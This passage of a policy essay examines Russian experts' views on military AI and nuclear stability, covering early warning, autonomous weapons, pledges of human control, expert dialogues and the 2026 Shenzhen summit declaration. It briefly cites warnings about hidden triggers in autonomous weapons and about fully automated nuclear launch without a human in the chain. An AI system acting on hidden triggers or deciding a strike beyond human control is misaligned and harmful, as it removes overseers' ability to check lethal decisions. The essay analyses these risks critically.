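Romashkina and Stefanovich give many specific examples of military AI, whereas Karasev found almost none when he wrote his companion article. Ukrainian drones carry a small computer, the Skynode S, which uses computer vision to find targets when jamming cuts off satellite navigation and radio. Russia has fitted its Su-57 fighter with an "electronic co-pilot", and several countries, including Russia, use AI in long-range radars to pick out military objects among hundreds of signals. But Romashkina and Stefanovich also list remote-controlled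 ground vehicles, so their survey is a better guide to the spread of robots in war than to the spread of AI.

Romashkina and Stefanovich go further than Karasev in their section on nuclear forces. They say that the greatest threat at the strategic level may come from AI that helps an attacker find and target nuclear forces in real time, using large constellations of satellites. This weakens Arbatov's reassurance that three or four reconnaissance satellites, each away for more than ten hours at a time, could not keep track of Russia's mobile missiles. Four evenly spaced satellites would leave gaps of at least two and a half hours, while a hundred could leave gaps of about six minutes. AI would matter because human analysts could not keep up with that many pictures.

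The authors add that an attacker who had located submarines, bombers and mobile missiles would still need weapons that could quickly reach the most remote places where they operate. They think drones might do this if launched close to the target, and they cite Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers and Israel's strikes on Iranian missile and nuclear sites. Those attacks are limited evidence, because the authors themselves describe the weapons as remotely controlled and the bombers were parked at known bases. Neither case shows that an attacker could follow moving launchers across a large country, or submarines under the sea.

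AI could also help the defender. By combining intelligence from many sources, it could make a surprise attack much harder to prepare in secret, and it could plan patrol routes that keep submarines, aircraft and mobile missiles away from danger. The authors also expect it to help in "autonomous command and control systems" that would deliver a launch order under any conditions. They see such systems as protection against a disarming strike, whereas Karasev saw too much autonomy in command as the worst danger. Both can be right if AI only finds a working route for an order a human has given, but Karasev's warning applies if it also determines whether an attack has taken place. Stefanovich has written that a human always remains in the chain in Perimeter, but that full automation is technically feasible and might be considered again if strategic stability deteriorated quickly.

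Under American plans, the Golden Dome missile defence system would use AI to coordinate sensors, launchers and interceptors. Romashkina and Stefanovich expect AI on board Russian missiles to help them get past such defences. They decline to give a single verdict on AI's effects, but say it could increase strategic stability if there is international oversight, or at least cooperation to understand how it affects nuclear forces.

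### Confidence in retaliation

The conclusion that AI "could go either way" gives little help in predicting when it will be dangerous. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, argues more specifically that the more confident a nuclear power is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. A country that fears its forces would not survive such a strike has more reason to accept the risks of automation.

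Horowitz's argument fits the Russian case uncomfortably well, because Moscow fears a disarming conventional strike. By his reasoning, that fear alone could push Russia towards risky automation, even if Arbatov and his co-authors are right that such a strike would fail. Stefanovich describes the same mechanism in his remark about fully automated retaliation. The drop from 270 warheads to 135 also matters more under this reasoning than in purely military terms, because it could reduce a government's confidence long before it made retaliation impossible.

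Horowitz also explains why the danger may change over time. When a technology is new, people often expect more of it than it can do and stop looking for its errors. Later they may trust it less than it deserves. Stefanovich expects people to understand AI's limits better as they use it more, which would correct the early overconfidence. Distrust could undo the benefit that Karasev hopes for, since software that correctly identifies a false alarm is useless if officers ignore it. Horowitz says it is too early in militaries' adoption of AI in nuclear systems for anyone to judge its effects from evidence.

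### Rivalry and Russian military thought

Karasev ends with policy, where he feared an arms race. A 2016 US government report described a leading American role in coordinating AI research around the world. By 2019 a US national commission was listing the "erosion of U.S. military advantage" among the threats from AI. China wanted to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Karasev noted that neither Russia nor China had published a strategy for military AI.

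Russia made AI a priority of its state armaments programme in 2021, and its Defence Ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022, according to Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (2025). They studied Russian and Chinese writing on AI and war from 2014 to 2024, including military journals, official documents and news reports. They trace Russian thinking back to Soviet theorists, who believed that mechanisation, nuclear weapons and information technology had each transformed war.

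Romashkina and Stefanovich write in much the same tradition. They predict that technical progress will change how armies fight more than geography or politics will, and that military dominance will depend on the quality of algorithms as well as the size of armies. But Puranen and Kukkola find that the war in Ukraine has, at least for now, turned Russian attention back to winning large conventional wars. They also caution that debates among Russian military scholars do not entirely match how the Defence Ministry prepares for war. Similarly, IMEMO's authors rely largely on published sources, so the uses of AI they describe are not proof of what Russia's nuclear forces have adopted.

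## Proposals for rules and the dialogues with foreign experts

Arbatov wants to rebuild arms control by treaty, beginning with Russia and the United States. He said at a Moscow conference in late 2025, which Antonov covered for Reuters, that the two countries should preserve New START, agree on a new treaty, and then include China, Britain and France in the dialogue. He thought Moscow and Washington should resume talks on strategic stability once the war in Ukraine was over.

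The first step is no longer possible. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the war was still going on in November 2026. Negotiators of a new treaty would lack several years of inspection data.

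Arbatov has a good reason for putting Russia and the United States first. By SIPRI's estimate, China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025. If all three countries accepted a ceiling of 1,550, China could more than double its arsenal. A ceiling of 600 would require Russia and the United States to cut their deployed strategic warheads by about 61 per cent, and a freeze at present levels would leave China permanently behind. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller. A two-country treaty postpones this problem, but Washington may not accept limits that ignore the growth of China's arsenal.

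Arbatov's proposed rules for new technology, such as those from 2017 on gliders and anti-satellite tests, mostly concern hardware. Such rules work whether or not AI guides the weapon, because an inspector can count a glider without examining its software. They do little about AI in early warning systems or headquarters, where inspectors may have nothing to count.

Stefanovich suggests that negotiators could start with a narrow category, such as ground-launched hypersonic weapons, and widen the limits later. He also thinks countries might need fewer nuclear warheads if hypersonic weapons delivered them more reliably. But smaller arsenals would not necessarily be more stable, because an attacker who needed fewer warheads to destroy each silo could have a stronger incentive to strike first.

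### Statements, transparency and shared terms

Stefanovich's 2025 article accepts that universal rules for new technology will be hard to agree on. He proposes that, until such rules exist, each country could state on its own what it considers acceptable and what it would always treat as unacceptable and likely to lead to rapid escalation. His examples are Russia's promise not to be the first to place weapons in space and an American initiative on the responsible military use of AI. He calls such statements far from ideal but perhaps good enough as first steps.

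He also wants some transparency about the chain of decisions between an operator and a weapon, for instance in anti-ship missiles and air defences, and about how officers use decision-support systems in early warning. A government might explain which sensors must detect an attack before its software reports one. That could reassure a rival who fears a false alarm, but an attacker would also learn which sensors to blind or deceive. Governments are more likely to disclose general procedures, such as who must confirm an alarm.

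His most modest idea is shared glossaries. When governments are not talking constructively, agreed definitions of terms such as "artificial intelligence" could help Track II dialogue, the unofficial talks between experts from different countries. He cites a 2023 lexicon on space security from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, but warns that a glossary could itself become a problem. The effort seems worthwhile, because Moscow and Washington used "strategic stability" in different senses for years.

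In a September 2026 essay for Russia in Global Affairs, Stefanovich goes further, arguing that lasting peaceful coexistence requires both understanding other countries' "real red lines" and not crossing them, and legally binding limits on what states may do and the means they may use.

This seems to clash with the *Strategic Review*, whose editors consider it obvious that traditional arms control cannot control AI, but the two views are compatible if the law limits weapons and conduct. A treaty could cap the number of space-based interceptors or forbid attacks on warning satellites. Other countries could observe many violations regardless of the software involved. A legal limit on software would face Karasev's objection that nobody can verify what a neural network has learned. Binding rules could reduce the damage AI might do to strategic stability, but they could not ensure that a warning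 system interprets its data correctly.

### Autonomous weapons

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. A formal group of government experts took over the work in 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty.

Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It also points out that states have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. In December 2023 Russia was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, which 152 supported.

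Stefanovich comes close to this position when he calls the total abolition of autonomy in combat systems "unrealistic". He is right, since air defences on ships already have to react faster than a person can. But many supporters of a treaty do not ask for total abolition. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, proposed in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to regulate the rest. Stefanovich's remark does not address that proposal, and his call for transparency about decision chains would fit into it. That call also goes somewhat further than Moscow's view that human control is each state's own business.

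Karasev's 2020 chapter gives some support to both camps. He warns about hidden triggers, unclear responsibility and operators who never see their victims, which are all reasons to restrict autonomous weapons. But he also notes that a government could turn a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one by changing its software, which would make a ban hard to verify and gives reason to doubt that it would hold.

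### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Stefanovich writes that American attempts to impose "meaningful human control", which China has supported to some extent, ignore how sensitive nuclear command is and "appear rather cynical". As evidence, he notes that the head of US Strategic Command has said AI will enhance nuclear command and control. He adds that the US Space Force has a $99.7 million contract with the company Anduril for software that exchanges and processes data from military satellites, including those used for early warning.

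The United States can use software to process satellite data and still keep its promise to leave the decision to people, so this evidence does not show that the pledge is insincere. Stefanovich makes a better point in a footnote about people who approve decisions that AI-assisted systems suggest, as with Lavender, which Israel used to designate targets in Gaza. A president who relied on software in that way could keep the pledge and still add very little judgement of their own.

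Even so, there is a reasonable case for such pledges. They exclude fully automatic launch, which Karasev considered the gravest danger. Making one requires little change from a country that already leaves the decision to people, and may give its rivals less reason to automate. Russia could probably make the same promise without changing anything, since Stefanovich himself has written that Perimeter always keeps a human in the chain.

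Stefanovich is also inconsistent. The American initiative he praises as a useful first step is itself a set of voluntary pledges. Its first version, in February 2023, included human control over nuclear weapons, but Washington dropped that passage from the November version. Any pledge of human control depends on trust, because outsiders cannot inspect a command system to check whether a person makes the decision.

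### The dialogues before 2022

Several of the works behind these proposals came out of long-running projects with foreign partners.

| Channel | Partners | Start | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook | SIPRI, Stockholm | Conceived in 1993 | Translation, with a supplement by IMEMO |
| Work with the Carnegie Moscow Center | Carnegie Endowment, Washington | Center opened in 1994 | Books on arms reductions, missile defence and space |
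| Luxembourg Forum | Former officials, scientists and other experts from several countries | 2007 | Conferences, joint statements and books |
| Deep Cuts Commission | IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, and the Arms Control Association, Washington | 2013 | Reports in 2014, 2015 and 2016 |
| Primakov Readings | Foreign speakers at a conference in Moscow | 2015 | Annual debates, often with senior Russian officials |

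The SIPRI supplement made the clearest contribution on AI, because it published Karasev's chapter and made it available in English. It was meant to explain Russian thinking to foreign readers as well as to inform Russians. An annual of this kind is hard to connect with any particular government decision.

Arbatov and Dvorkin edited most of the Carnegie books on nuclear subjects. These were mainly about weapons and treaties, but the 2017 volume on entanglement also covered cyberattacks and errors in automated warning systems. It included both the Russian chapter and one by two Chinese experts, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, so readers could compare the two countries' concerns.

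Both men were also leading figures in the Luxembourg Forum, which the Russian businessman Viatcheslav Kantor founded. The forum dealt mainly with nuclear proliferation and arms reductions. Its meetings brought Russian experts together with former Western officials, including the former US defence secretary William Perry. The influence of such meetings is hard to separate from that of the participants' many other contacts.

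The Deep Cuts Commission made more specific recommendations. Oznobishchev represented IMEMO on the commission, which also included German, American and other Russian experts. Its three reports dealt mainly with nuclear reductions, European security and preventing military incidents rather than with AI. In 2018 it urged Moscow and Washington to extend New START, which they did in 2021. This does not prove that the commission influenced them, because many other experts had urged the same thing, Moscow had already offered an extension, and Joe Biden had promised one during his campaign.

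The Primakov Readings give IMEMO more direct access to officials. Vladimir Putin spoke there in 2016, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov has spoken there regularly. A minister's presence shows the institute's standing in Moscow, but ministers also use such events to present settled policy. Arbatov's work on START I is much better evidence of influence than anything known from these five channels.

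### What changed after the invasion

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 broke up much of this network. In April, Russia's Justice Ministry cancelled the registration of Carnegie's Moscow office, forcing it to close. Carnegie opened a centre for Russia and Eurasia in Berlin the following year. Dmitri Trenin, who had directed the Moscow office since 2008, stayed in Russia and now works at IMEMO.

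Western governments and institutions also withdrew. The day after the invasion began, Germany's main science organisations recommended freezing cooperation with Russian state institutions, which include IMEMO. This removed much of the basis for joint work with German institutes such as IFSH. In April, Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on Kantor, which made it much harder for Western experts to take part in the Luxembourg Forum.

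Even after the invasion, in April 2022, SIPRI published a report on hypersonic missiles and export controls by Stefanovich and its own researcher Kolja Brockmann. For the *Strategic Review*, however, IMEMO's partner is MGIMO, in Moscow. Foreigners can still read the Center's work in the *Review* in English, but a foreign co-author is a stronger check because they can challenge a claim before it is published.

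The Primakov Readings continued, and Lavrov spoke there in 2023 and 2024. The Russian and Chinese governments have developed a shared vocabulary. Stefanovich notes in Russia in Global Affairs that their joint statements refer to "global strategic stability", which includes arms control and the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. This gives Russian experts an obvious subject to discuss with Chinese colleagues. Those discussions cannot replace the exchanges with Americans, because Moscow fears an American attack most.

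### Arbatov and Ryabkov

At the conference in late 2025, Arbatov warned that without Russian–American dialogue, a world of several nuclear powers could slide into "nuclear chaos". Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, then used the same phrase and called preventing such chaos "our common task".

When someone asked Ryabkov whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition, he said it could. By Antonov's account, he explained that Russia's recent work on nuclear deterrence would protect the country for decades. That may be true of a deliberate attack, since new missiles can make retaliation more certain. But they do not help leaders recognise a false alarm, which is the danger that Arbatov and Dvorkin stress. Ryabkov, a senior official, listened to Arbatov and borrowed his words, but this does not show that he accepted Arbatov's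 plan.

### The Shenzhen summit

A year later, an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons briefly seemed possible. On 11 November 2026 Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) ("SCMP learned of talks between China, Russia and the US on AI") relayed a report in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. The newspaper's sources said the three countries were discussing an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear sphere, and that their leaders might take it up in Shenzhen the following week. Putin's spokesman said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but China was against putting it on the agenda.

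Stefanovich told the Russian news site Lenta.ru on 16 November that a nuclear agreement at the summit was extremely unlikely. In a second comment to the site, he said that neither Russia nor China was currently interested in three-way talks on strategic offensive weapons.

He was right. Xi, Putin and Donald Trump met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The fourth point reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but it gives no date or agenda and does not mention AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

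The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The five nuclear powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, IMEMO's former partner in the Deep Cuts Commission. He told Renshaw and Hunnicutt that the reaffirmation was positive but that "we need much more than rhetoric". The promised dialogue is new, and the three governments could include AI in it because the declaration leaves the agenda open. There is no evidence that IMEMO influenced the text.

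Putin said at his press conference that the leaders had discussed AI's opportunities and threats, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, the Russian parliament's newspaper. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Putin also offered to strengthen international cooperation on governing AI. Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms to reduce misjudgements. The declaration left out this proposal, though it matches the concerns of IMEMO's authors more closely than anything in the text.

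The United States and China have gone further without Russia. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". An air defence system firing at a single missile would fall under the first rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained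 how the understanding will work.
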